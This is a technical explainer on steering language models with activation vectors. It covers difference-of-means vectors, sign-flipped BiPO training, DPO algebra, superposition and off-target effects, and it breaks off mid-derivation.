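# Sign-flipped training: isolating a behavioral direction from shared content

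## Background: how a model's behavior is steered along a direction

Steering changes a trained language model's behavior by making a small addition to its internal computation while the rest of the model stays fixed. This addition is called an *intervention*. The most common kind is a *steering vector*, a list of numbers added to the model's internal state while it produces text. Researchers have made steering vectors for honesty, refusal, personality traits and hundreds of narrower concepts. The method doesn't require retraining the model and adds almost no computation, but nobody can tell what a vector represents by looking at it.

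Suppose someone wants a more honest model and builds a vector that points from false answers toward true ones, using TruthfulQA, a popular set of questions about common misconceptions. The true and false answers in that set also differ in surface features such as word count, hedging and the number of negations. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six such features, without access to the questions. It told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and negation was the strongest cue. Some of this is expected, since the right reply to a misconception is often a denial. But a vector built from these answers may push the model toward honesty, denial, a certain length or tone, or all of them together, and a user who sees the TruthfulQA score go up cannot tell which of them raised it.

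Sign-flipped training is a proposed method that trains a single intervention in two settings at once, so that adding it produces honest answers and subtracting it produces dishonest ones. Anything the two settings share, such as the topic or language of the answers, should then cancel, leaving only the direction of the behavior. Negation in TruthfulQA would not cancel, however, because it goes with the true answers and not with the false ones.

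### Activations, vectors and coefficients

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, often of several thousand numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the account of this process that most later work uses. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it:

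$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l)$$

The running sum is the *residual stream*, and the numbers in it at any given point are *activations*. Since the layers already work by addition, an outside program can add a term of its own. At some chosen layer it replaces $h$ with

$$h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is the *steering coefficient*. The vector fixes a line through the space of activations, and the coefficient fixes how far to move along that line and which way. At $\alpha = 0$ the model is unchanged. The later layers are not linear, so doubling $\alpha$ need not double the change in the answer.

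Coefficients from different papers are not comparable, because papers scale the steering vector differently and add it at different tokens. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tried seven coefficients between −1.5 and 1.5 and added the vector only at the last token of the input. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, rescale $v$ to length one, multiply it by the size of each token's activation, and apply it to every token the model generates.

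### Contrastive pairs and what survives them

Most steering vectors come from *contrastive pairs*, two texts that differ only in which of two opposite behaviors, or *poles*, they show. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) describe a pair made of two copies of a multiple-choice question, one ending with the letter of the answer that shows the behavior and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. In *AntiPaSTO*, Clark (2026) uses prompts that stop before any answer. For example, one prompt begins "You are honest", its partner begins "You are dishonest", and both then ask for the capital of France. Clark puts the overlap between the two resulting activations, called *shared content*, at about 95%.

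The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract the average activation at one pole from the average at the other, which gives the *difference of means*. This removes whatever is equal on both sides but keeps every average difference, including unwanted ones, which are easy to find. In the cold-to-warm dataset of *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026), the answer at one extreme was longer than the one at the other in 79.5% of cases, with a mean gap of 7.7 words. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a vector meant to capture reasoning about whether one sentence follows from another. When the model's mistakes fall mostly in one class, such a vector picks up a preference for one answer label.

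Xenos and colleagues measured how much a confound can damage a steering vector by planting one on purpose. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark that scores how well steering methods add concepts to a model's answers, and built a training set in which about 90% of the examples came from one topic. A vector made from plain averages then had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, where 1 would mean the same direction. Its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. When they removed the topic component by hand, using topic labels that a normal user would not have, the score rose to 0.583, which is good evidence that the topic caused the drop. Pairs that share an instruction would have guarded against this confound, but not against length or negation.

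Balancing the data helps, but it does not remove every bias. Tan and colleagues randomly assigned the letters A and B to the desired answer so that their vectors would not encode a letter. Steering still moved the model more easily toward desired answers labeled with one letter than with the other, and the favored letter varied by behavior. This bias may come from how the model responds to steering, in which case rebalancing the pairs would not remove it.

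### Interventions on weights

An intervention can also change the model's weights, the fixed matrices that its layers multiply activations by. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of them. *LoRA*, or low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, freezes the original matrix $W$ and learns a small addition to it. With a steering coefficient in front, the new matrix is

$$W + \alpha BA$$

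where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. Their shared inner dimension, the rank $r$, can be as small as one or two. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 4, LoRA trains 32,768 numbers in place of some 16.8 million. Training starts with $B$ at zero, so that the model begins exactly where the original left off.

For an input $x$, LoRA changes the layer's output by $\alpha BAx$, which depends on $x$, whereas a steering vector adds the same $\alpha v$ for every input. LoRA is therefore more flexible, but it can also learn more things it wasn't meant to.

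### Training by likelihood and by preference

A vector or a LoRA can be the product of training as well as of subtraction, and then everything hangs on the loss, the number that training tries to make small. In *likelihood training* the data are prompts $x$ with target answers $y$, and the loss is

$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Each token of the target answer adds to the loss. The amount is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a token at probability 0.5 adds 0.69 and one at 0.9 adds 0.11. If the honest answers in the training set are also chatty, the loss therefore falls as the model becomes chattier.

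*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, works with two answers to each prompt, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. The loss starts from the gain of each answer, which is the change in its log-likelihood:

$$g(y) = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p_0(y \mid x)$$

Here $p$ is the probability under the model in training and $p_0$ the probability under a frozen reference model. In steering, these are the same model with the intervention switched on and off. A positive gain means that the answer has become likelier than it was under the reference. For one pair of answers the loss is

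$$-\log \sigma\big( \beta\, [\, g(y_w) - g(y_l)\, ] \big)$$

The margin is the difference between the two gains. The constant $\beta$ scales it, and a small $\beta$ lets the model drift further from the reference before the loss levels off. The function $\sigma$ maps the scaled margin to a number between 0 and 1, which one can read as the probability that the model ranks the pair correctly.

At the start the two models agree, so the margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. If training then raises the log-likelihood of the preferred answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected one by 3, the scaled margin with $\beta = 0.1$ is 0.5 and the loss drops to 0.47. Each training step pushes the likelihood of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected one down, and it pushes harder on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. The loss depends only on the margin, so it can fall even while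 both answers become less likely, as long as the log-likelihood of the rejected one falls further.

The subtraction in DPO also cancels any part of the implied reward that depends only on the prompt, which Rafailov and colleagues prove has no effect on the ranking. Any difference between the two answers remains, as it does with the difference of means, so if the preferred answers tend to be longer, the loss falls as the model favors length. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* that BiPO, the sign-flipped version of DPO, swaps the two answers when the coefficient is negative.

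### Features, superposition and "monosemantic"

Steering assumes that a behavior corresponds to a direction. The explicit form of this assumption is the *linear representation hypothesis*, according to which an activation is roughly a sum of directions, one per concept, each weighted by how strongly its concept is present. A concept together with its direction is called a *feature*.

Single neurons are a poor place to look for concepts because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called *polysemantic*, while a neuron or direction that represents only one concept is called *monosemantic*.

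One proposed cause is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in very small networks, where a slight nonlinearity was enough to produce it. When directions outnumber dimensions, they cannot all be at right angles, so measuring along one also picks up a little of others. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) call this cross-talk in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Cross-talk causes little trouble when features are rare, because overlapping features seldom occur together and a nonlinear step can discard the faint false readings.

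A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) tries to undo superposition. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation $x$ as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where the $d_i$ are directions from a large learned dictionary, $b$ is a constant, and the $f_i$ are the strengths of the features. Its loss has a term for reconstruction error and a penalty on the strengths, which keeps most of them at zero. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 directions on 8 billion activations.

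Bounds set out by Shi and colleagues imply that any 131,072 directions of unit length in 512 dimensions include a pair with an overlap of at least 0.04. That overlap is small, but the squared overlaps of one direction with all the others add up to at least 255 on average, compared with 1 for its overlap with itself. Pushing along exactly the right direction for one feature therefore still slightly changes the linear readings of many others. Whether those changes affect the model's behavior depends on how the later layers process them.

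Evidence that a direction is monosemantic is also weaker than it tends to look. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) measures the "semantic purity" of a steering vector by having a language model name the most prominent concept the vector introduced into each answer, then scoring how similar those names are across instructions. This detects a vector that adds different concepts to different answers, but it would probably miss one that always adds honesty and a little hedging, because the language model names only the most prominent concept.

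### A feature is not yet an axis

In an SAE like the one Bricken and colleagues used, a feature's strength is zero when the feature is absent and positive when it is present. An *axis*, by contrast, has two opposite ends. "Mentions apple trees" is a natural feature with no obvious opposite, while honesty and dishonesty look like the ends of an axis. Even so, subtracting honesty could mean making the model answer without regard to truth or making it lie, and these may well be separate features with separate directions.

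Superposition can also make two unrelated features look like opposite ends of one axis. Shi and colleagues work through a case in which a single dimension stores two such features by pointing them in opposite directions, so that $h = f_1 - f_2$. Let $f_1$ be "written in French" and $f_2$ be "mentions a dog", each 0 or 1. French text with no dog gives +1, non-French text that mentions a dog gives −1, and text with both features or neither gives 0. If both features are rare, this code is efficient, and a simple nonlinear decoder recovers each almost perfectly. A steering vector along that dimension would bring out French with one sign and dogs with the other. It would respond very well to a change of sign even though it doesn't control a single behavior.

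### Stronger, reversible, clean

Papers on steering claim that a method changes the behavior more, that it works in both directions, and that it changes nothing else. These claims are easy to confuse, but only the last is about how cleanly the method steers.

The strength of a steering effect is the easiest property to show. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), three steering methods raised Llama-3.3-70B's share of honest answers from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2% on MASK, which tests whether models contradict their own stated beliefs under pressure. These gains are large, but they don't rule out other changes in the answers.

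Testing reversibility requires running the method with negative coefficients. Im and Li did so for seven behaviors, with multipliers from −0.5 to −3, and the difference of means beat the other recipes on all of them. Averages can make steering look more reliable than it is, however. Tan and colleagues looked at individual inputs and found several behaviors for which almost half of the inputs moved the wrong way. Reversibility also concerns only the odd part of an effect, which changes sign with the coefficient. The effect can also have an even part, such as garbled text under both signs.

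A method can be strong and perfectly reversible but still change traits other than the one it targets. For example, a vector meant to steer honesty might consist of one unit of honesty and half a unit of length. A coefficient of +2 raises honesty by 2 and length by 1, and a coefficient of −2 lowers them by the same amounts, so length changes along with honesty at every setting.

To check whether steering is clean, we have to measure behaviors that nobody meant to change. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They built difference-of-means vectors for 67 behaviors, kept the roughly 50 per model that reliably changed the behavior they were built for, and scored the steered answers on all 67. Steering one behavior significantly shifted about 22 to 33 others. The typical shift was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale,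 compared with about 0.007 for random directions, so these *off-target effects* are not noise. Answer length explained at most 19% of them.

Some off-target effects would occur even with a pure vector. A model that explains more thoroughly will be less concise, whichever vector is used, and Ong and colleagues found that one pattern, elaboration against terseness, accounted for about 64% of the variation in their results. But the same pattern explained only 8.6 to 10.0% of the variation in unsteered text, so the steering itself must create much of the coupling. Comparing the vectors themselves can't show whether they are pure, because the similarity between two steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in how steering one behavior affected another. A fair comparison between methods has to measure the other behaviors directly, with the methods matched for their effect on the target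 behavior, because a vector with little effect on its target will also have little effect on other behaviors.

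## Difference-of-means steering: cancellation by subtraction

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method for computing a difference-of-means vector, *contrastive activation addition* (CAA). Many papers cite the published version as Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), because it gives the first author a different surname. CAA involves no training, so any method that trains under both signs has to improve on subtraction alone.

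### From multiple-choice questions to a vector

A contrastive pair in CAA is two copies of a multiple-choice question that differ only in the final answer letter. One question in the corrigibility set asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang, and the options are (A) yes and (B) no. The model reads both copies, and a program records the residual stream at the answer letter in one chosen layer. For $n$ questions the steering vector is

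$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

where $h_i^{+}$ comes from the copy whose letter shows the behavior and $h_i^{-}$ from the other copy. CAA then adds $\alpha v$ at every token after the user's prompt. An earlier method, from Turner, Thiergart and colleagues in *Activation Addition*, used a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate".

The recipe assumes that a bare letter is enough to put the model in the state of having chosen that answer. Panickssery and colleagues checked this by having Llama 2 7B Chat continue from an appended letter, and the model typically justified whichever answer it had been given. BiPO trains on whole answers instead, so it doesn't rely on this assumption.

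Panickssery and colleagues built vectors for seven behaviors from 290 to 1,000 questions each. With a coefficient of 2, the sycophancy vector made the 7B model endorse a user's plan to eat only dessert, and with −2 the model recommended a balanced diet. On held-out multiple-choice questions, the 13B model gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. The sycophancy score on this test, however, started at 0.63 and fell under both signs, to 0.60 and 0.56. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it, depending on the vector and its sign.

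### What subtraction removes

Panickssery and colleagues argue that varying only the answer option cancels "other confounding variables". This is true only of variables that take the same value in both copies. Suppose an activation consists of three features: the target behavior, the topic and the tone. In one pair, the two activations are $(1, 3, 0.5)$ and $(-1, 3, -0.5)$. Then

$$(1,\; 3,\; 0.5) - (-1,\; 3,\; -0.5) = (2,\; 0,\; 1)$$

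Subtraction cancels the topic, even though it was the largest number in both activations. The tone remains because it differs between the poles, and adding more pairs of the same kind won't remove it.

The answer letter is a different case, since it differs within every pair. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations always separate by letter, whereas separation by behavior appears only about a third of the way through the layers. If $d$ is the difference between the activations for A and B, each pair contributes $+d$ or $-d$, depending on which letter the behavior's answer carries. When a share $q$ of those answers carry an A, the average keeps

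$$(2q - 1)\,d$$

The letter disappears from the vector when $q = 0.5$, and a fifth of it stays when $q = 0.6$. Assigning letters by coin flip over 300 questions typically leaves about 6%. Averaging over balanced pairs cancels the letter here, whereas a single pair would have kept it in full.

Subtraction can also leave some of the topic behind, because a model may have a feature for the behavior *on that topic*, such as agreeing with the user about politics. If the feature's strength is the product of target and topic, it equals 3 in one copy and −3 in the other, so the subtraction doubles it to 6. Such a feature averages out only if the questions cover enough different topics.

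There is some evidence that subtraction can leave part of the topic in the vector. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) built one sycophancy vector from questions about politics and another from questions about language-processing research, then tested each on the other subject. In the nine cases where a vector had a clear effect on its own subject, a median of 46.5% of that effect remained on the other subject. Part of the loss could have other causes, such as questions on one subject being harder to steer, but the vectors were evidently not free of their topic.

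### What pairing contributes

It is tempting to credit the pairing itself with the cancellation, but the formula can be rearranged:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i^{+} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i^{-}$$

The right side does not depend on how the examples are paired, so shuffling the negative examples to give each positive one a random partner produces exactly the same vector. Braun (2025) makes this point in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*.

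Pairing matters earlier, when someone collects the examples. Suppose the positive and negative examples came from two separate random draws of questions. For any one feature with variance $\sigma^2$ in each group, and correlation $\rho$ between the members of a pair, the variance of the estimated difference is

$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}$$

When the two groups are drawn separately, $\rho = 0$. If the topic has a standard deviation of 3 and each group has 100 examples, the topic part of the vector has a standard error of about 0.42, while the target part is 2. With matched questions, $\rho = 1$ for the topic and the error is zero. For a feature with $\rho = 0.95$, matched pairs give as accurate an estimate as twenty times as many unmatched examples. Matching doesn't change the expected vector if the unmatched groups draw on the same mix of questions. If their mixes differ, the topic difference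 biases the vector, and matching removes that bias too.

This kind of noise is a minor problem at the usual sample sizes. For each of 36 behaviors, Braun compared vectors from small random subsets of 500 pairs with the vector from all 500. For most behaviors, 150 pairs were enough to reach a cosine similarity above 0.95. The test slightly overstates the similarity, since the 150 pairs were among the 500.

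The calculation depends on correctly labeling the two members of each pair. As a control, Raj randomly flipped the labels in about half of the pairs and recomputed the vectors. The original vectors moved the probability of the target answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points in the intended direction, while the recomputed vectors had almost no effect. Random vectors of the same length also had almost no effect, so the result depends on the vector's direction and not only on its length.

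### In what sense the mean is optimal

Im and Li prove that the difference of means is the best steering vector under a particular definition of "best". They look for the $v$ that minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h^{+} - h^{-} - v \rVert^2$$

which is the average squared distance between a positive activation and its negative partner after the shift. Setting the derivative to zero gives $v = \mathbb{E}[h^{+} - h^{-}]$. Nothing in this objective refers to behavior. In the three-feature example, the vector $(2, 0, 1)$ has an error of 0, and the clean vector $(2, 0, 0)$ has an error of 1. The theorem therefore prefers the vector that carries the tone.

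This cancellation helps explain why some alternatives do worse. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which data vary most. If it is applied to the activations themselves, that direction may be the topic. If it is applied to the pair differences, it can still miss the behavior, because a shift that is identical in every pair has no variance. A classifier trained to tell the two groups apart tends to find a direction similar to the mean difference, but Im and Li's classifier vectors were much shorter.

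On Im and Li's multiple-choice questions, the difference of means also performed best for all seven behaviors with positive coefficients. For corrigibility, it raised the probability of the target answer to 85.7%, compared with 79.5% for the classifier and 64.3% for PCA on the differences. In free text, however, the classifier performed best on three of the seven behaviors. For corrigibility, the gap in GPT-4's ratings between positive and negative steering was 7.58 points with the classifier and 2.28 with the difference of means.

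Im and Li's most awkward result is that adding the difference-of-means vector lowered the probability of the desired answer on questions that the model already answered in the desired way. The drop occurred for all seven behaviors and ranged from 6.6 to 53.3 points, while the classifier vector raised the probability on all seven. Im and Li point out that the objective accounts only for how negative examples move, not for what happens to positive ones. In the example, steering moves a positive activation from $(1, 3, 0.5)$ to $(3, 3, 1.5)$, beyond anything in the data. A shorter vector overshoots less, so the classifier's advantage here may come from its length and not from a cleaner direction.

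### When pairs disagree

Braun tested CAA on Llama 2 7B Chat across 36 behaviors, using 250 training pairs and 500 test questions for each, and measured how much steering changed the gap between the scores (logits) that the model gave to the two answers. Steering moved the average gap the right way for most behaviors, but it moved the gap the wrong way on about a third of individual questions, which agrees with what Tan and colleagues found. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behavior.

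Two measurements on the training activations predicted which behaviors would steer well. *Directional agreement* is the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the final vector. *Separability* is the distance between the two groups' means along the vector, divided by the typical spread within a group. Both correlated significantly with the size of the steering effect and with the share of questions on which steering had an effect in the intended direction. They take very little compute, so they are a useful way to identify behaviors that may steer poorly before trying to steer them.

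Braun also divided the average length of the pair differences by the length of the final vector. The ratio was about 2 for the most steerable behaviors and more than 4 for the least steerable. If all the differences had the same length, ratios of 2 and 4 would mean average cosines with the vector of 0.5 and 0.25. The vector would then account for about a quarter of a typical difference's squared length at a ratio of 2 and a sixteenth at a ratio of 4. The answer letter must make up some of the rest, but some is probably the behavior itself, represented differently from one question to the next. Averaging cancels that variation along with the noise.

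Braun also tested whether better prompts would help, using seven formats that added instructions to show or avoid the behavior, worked examples, or both. With instructions and no appended answer, vectors computed from only ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the full-data vector for most behaviors. The pairs agreed much better, probably because they all contained the same contrast between instructions. Yet steering did not become more reliable, and in every format it had the opposite of the intended effect on between 29% and 43% of questions. Directional agreement can therefore help distinguish behaviors that are easy to steer from those that are not, but raising it by changing the prompt does not make a behavior easier to steer.

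For the same behavior, vectors from different formats also pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, although on average they steered about equally well. This makes it hard to call any one of them *the* direction of the behavior. Each format leaves its own differences between the poles, which end up in the vector.

Braun suggests that steering works poorly when it applies one constant shift to a behavior that the model does not represent along one line. Other linear directions separated the two groups even for behaviors that steered badly, but this is weak support because 1,000 training points in 4,096 dimensions can almost always be separated perfectly, whatever their labels. In the earlier and shorter *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested only CAA on a single model, but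 they expect their findings to hold for BiPO because it also adds a constant vector.

### The price of a usable push

A vector that works on its target behavior may still do too much harm to the model's other abilities. Raj measured this in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, for seven behaviors and both signs, or 56 cases in all. For each case, Raj picked the layer where steering worked best, then the coefficient that gave the largest effect while keeping losses on three tests of knowledge and reasoning within a set limit. Raj then fixed these choices and measured both the effect and the losses on new questions.

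| Allowed loss (percentage points) | Cases with a usable coefficient | Cases that held up on fresh questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

Most failures at the strictest budget came from not meeting the loss limit. Some of these may reflect statistical uncertainty, since Raj required the lower confidence bound to stay within the budget. The effect on the target was rarely the problem, averaging 12.5 points on the questions used for selection and 12.4 on fresh ones.

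Skills outside the three protected tests declined more. With the coefficients chosen for the 3-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by an average of 10.24 points. This estimate is based on 64 questions per model, and only 14 of the 56 cases individually showed a clear drop. Still, the result suggests that a vector can pass its safety checks and harm skills those checks don't cover.

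Raj also had the models write free text, which another language model scored from 0 to 4 for the target behavior:

| Behavior | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moves in opposite directions when the vector's sign is flipped. Steering either way made the model hallucinate slightly more, so that effect is almost entirely even (the same under both signs). Refusal fell under both signs, and much of its change is also even. This split into even and odd parts is rough because Raj chose the positive and negative coefficients separately, and they may differ in size. Subtraction could hardly have prevented the even effects, because it cancels what the two training activations have in common, and these effects arise later, when the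 vector disturbs the model as it generates text.

### When the shared part is needed

*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (Kuli, 2026), a study of emotion in a speech model, complicates the impression so far that shared content is something to remove. The model was Moshi, an open model that listens and speaks at the same time. Kuli fed it 800 recordings for each of four emotions (angry, happy, sad and surprised), averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average for neutral recordings by the same ten speakers. Moshi then read out 720 emotionally neutral sentences with one of the resulting vectors added at three layers, and a separate classifier scored the emotion in its voice.

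Steering toward sadness worked very well, with an average sadness score of 0.650, compared with 0.448 for real sad speech. Steering toward anger reached an anger score of only 0.177, compared with 0.717 for real angry speech, and the voice scored higher for happiness (0.328) than for anger. The surprise vector also produced mostly happiness. Random vectors of the same size changed little. Moshi represents the differences between these emotions, since a simple linear classifier could tell angry, happy and surprised activations apart about two thirds of the time, compared with one third for guessing. Some of the shortfall in anger comes from Moshi's voice, since real angry recordings kept only 40% of their anger score when Kuli passed them through the model's own audio output.

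Similarity between the vectors explains much of the confusion. At layer 24, Kuli built each vector twice, once from each half of the speakers. The two anger vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.65, compared with 0.60 between anger and surprise. To find what the four emotions have in common, Kuli scaled their vectors to length one and took the leading component, the direction $s$ that captures the largest share of them. It accounted for 61–64% of the total squared singular value at the three steered layers.

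That percentage is weaker evidence than it seems, because subtracting the same neutral average from all four vectors is enough to make them similar. If the four emotions and neutral speech were all equally far apart, any two emotion vectors would have a cosine of 0.5, and their leading component would carry $(1 + 3 \times 0.5)/4 = 62.5\%$. The emotions' uneven alignment with $s$ is better evidence. Equal spacing would give each emotion vector a cosine of 0.79 with $s$, but at layer 24 the cosines were between 0.89 and 0.94 for anger, happiness and surprise, and only 0.245 for sadness. The first three therefore seem to share something that sadness mostly lacks. Kuli groups them as high-arousal emotions, so arousal is a natural guess for what $s$ represents, although the study did not test it.

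If the shared part is what blurs these emotions together, removing it should pull them apart. Kuli kept a fraction $\beta$ of it,

$$v(\beta) = v - (1-\beta)\,(v \cdot s)\,s$$

and rescaled the result to the original strength. The scores for the requested emotion, over 240 sentences each, were:

| Shared part kept | Angry | Happy | Sad | Surprised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.184 | 0.503 | 0.647 | 0.139 |
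| 50% | 0.288 | 0.510 | 0.644 | 0.044 |
| 25% | 0.119 | 0.534 | 0.658 | 0.043 |
| 0% | 0.016 | 0.205 | 0.701 | 0.031 |

Removing half of the shared part raised the anger score by more than half, lowered the competing happiness score from 0.334 to 0.162, and made the speech easier to understand. Removing all of it left the vector nearly useless for anger, with a score of 0.016. Kuli describes this score as below the unsteered rate, but that looks like a mistake. Elsewhere the paper gives unsteered speech an anger score of 0.001, and the 0.601 listed beside the sweep appears to be the unsteered score for *neutral*. Surprise got worse at every step, and sadness, which had little of the shared part to lose, barely changed.

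The rescaling may exaggerate the collapse. For an emotion whose cosine with $s$ is 0.89 to 0.94, removing $s$ leaves less than half of the vector's length, so restoring the strength multiplies what remains, including noise, by two to three. The study also tested only one compressed model and used one automatic classifier, with no human listeners. Still, if the shared part is only a contaminant, it is hard to explain why the results improve at 50% and then collapse at 0%.

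"Shared" means something different here than in a contrastive pair. Kuli had already subtracted neutral speech, which removed what an emotion has in common with its absence, and $s$ is what several *emotions* have in common after that. The experiment therefore doesn't show that CAA discards anything useful. But if someone had chosen angry and happy speech as the two poles of one axis, arousal would be present on both sides and would cancel as shared content, as the topic does in a pair of multiple-choice questions. The remaining vector might separate anger from happiness very well in recordings and still fail to make a calm voice sound angry.

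This loss matters when the model wouldn't represent the lost content without steering. Subtracting out a question's topic is harmless because the user's prompt supplies a topic at inference. But if the input is a neutral sentence, any arousal has to come from the vector.

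## What training under both signs adds: the algebra

Difference-of-means steering subtracts stored activations, so anyone can check what the subtraction removes. Sign-flipped training has no such step and starts with only a loss and a vector of zeros, so any cancellation has to come from the gradients of the loss. Cao, Zhang and colleagues, who introduced BiPO in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, argue intuitively that if a vector points from the opposite behavior to the target behavior, its reverse should point back, and that training both directions should make the vector more precise. Whether it does depends on the loss. The derivation below is independent of their paper and needs only the loss functions and a little calculus.

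### With a likelihood loss, the second sign does the subtracting

Take one prompt and two answers: $y_+$, which shows the target pole, and $y_-$, which shows the opposite one. Let $\log p(y \mid v)$ be the log-likelihood of an answer when a program adds $v$ to the model's activations. Likelihood training under both signs minimizes

$$L(v) = -\log p(y_+ \mid +v) - \log p(y_- \mid -v)$$

Now let $g_+$ and $g_-$ be the gradients of $\log p(y_+ \mid v)$ and $\log p(y_- \mid v)$ at $v = 0$. Each is a list of numbers, one per dimension, for how quickly that answer becomes likelier as $v$ grows in that dimension. The second term of the loss contains $-v$, and the chain rule brings the minus sign to the front:

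$$\nabla L(0) = -(g_+ - g_-)$$

Training moves against the gradient, so the first step goes along $g_+ - g_-$. With the positive sign alone, it would go along $g_+$. If both answers are chatty, a push toward chattiness makes both more likely, so it appears in both gradients. The subtraction removes it, as it removed the topic in the three-feature example, whereas training on $y_+$ alone would keep all of it.

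After the first step the picture is more mixed. For any function $f(v)$, the odd and even parts are

$$o(v) = \frac{f(v) - f(-v)}{2}, \qquad e(v) = \frac{f(v) + f(-v)}{2}$$

Splitting both log-likelihoods this way turns the loss into

$$L(v) = -\big[\,o_+(v) - o_-(v)\,\big] - \big[\,e_+(v) + e_-(v)\,\big]$$

This is exact for a vector of any size. The odd parts subtract and the even parts add, so the loss removes shared effects that reverse with the sign but keeps those that don't. For example, a vector might suppress the model's habitual disclaimers whichever way it points. If neither answer in the training set has a disclaimer, both answers become more likely under both signs, and the loss counts the gain twice.

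For the shared part to cancel in each step, both signs must also be present in the same batch. BiPO draws one sign at random for each batch. With a likelihood loss, this would produce steps along $g_+$ in some batches and along $-g_-$ in others, so the shared part would cancel only on average over many batches.

### With DPO, the rejected answer has already done it

In DPO both answers appear under each sign. Write the margin from the DPO loss as a function of the vector:

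$$\Delta(v) = \log\frac{p(y_+ \mid v)}{p(y_+ \mid 0)} - \log\frac{p(y_- \mid v)}{p(y_- \mid 0)}$$

Training with the positive sign minimizes $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta(v))$. For the negative sign, BiPO reverses the vector and swaps the two answers, which gives $-\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta(-v))$. At the start $\Delta = 0$ and $\sigma = 1/2$, and the two minus signs in the second expression cancel when one takes its gradient. Both terms therefore have the same gradient at $v = 0$:

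$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,(g_+ - g_-)$$

Ordinary one-sided DPO already updates the vector along $g_+ - g_-$, because the rejected answer supplies the subtracted term, so flipping the sign adds nothing to this subtraction. Cao and colleagues start their vector at zero, so the first BiPO update for a given batch is the same whichever sign the program draws.

The optimizer weakens this cancellation a little. Cao and colleagues use AdamW, which moves every coordinate by about the same distance on its first step, with the gradient determining only the direction. If the topic's contribution to the gradient has canceled to 1% of its original size in some coordinate, and nothing else affects that coordinate, the coordinate still moves as far as the rest. Later steps average over batches, so consistent differences have more effect than remainders that vary between batches.

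Training against whole answers fixes one failure that plain subtraction allows. *What Can We Actually Steer?* describes earlier findings that some concepts are "anti-steerable", meaning the steering vector has the opposite of its intended effect. The margin of such a vector has a negative odd part, which a DPO loss under either sign would correct on the training pairs.

### Shared is not the same as equal

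Both answers can depend on the same thing to different degrees. Let the first coordinate stand for honesty and the second for chattiness, with

$$g_+ = (1, 2), \qquad g_- = (0, 4)$$

Chattiness makes both answers more likely, but its effect on the opposite answer is twice as large. The difference is $(1, -2)$, so the vector moves twice as far away from chattiness as it does toward honesty.

This can make the target answer *less* likely. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derived the condition for DPO on model weights, and the same algebra applies to a vector. After a small step of size $\eta$ along $g_+ - g_-$, the log-likelihoods change by about

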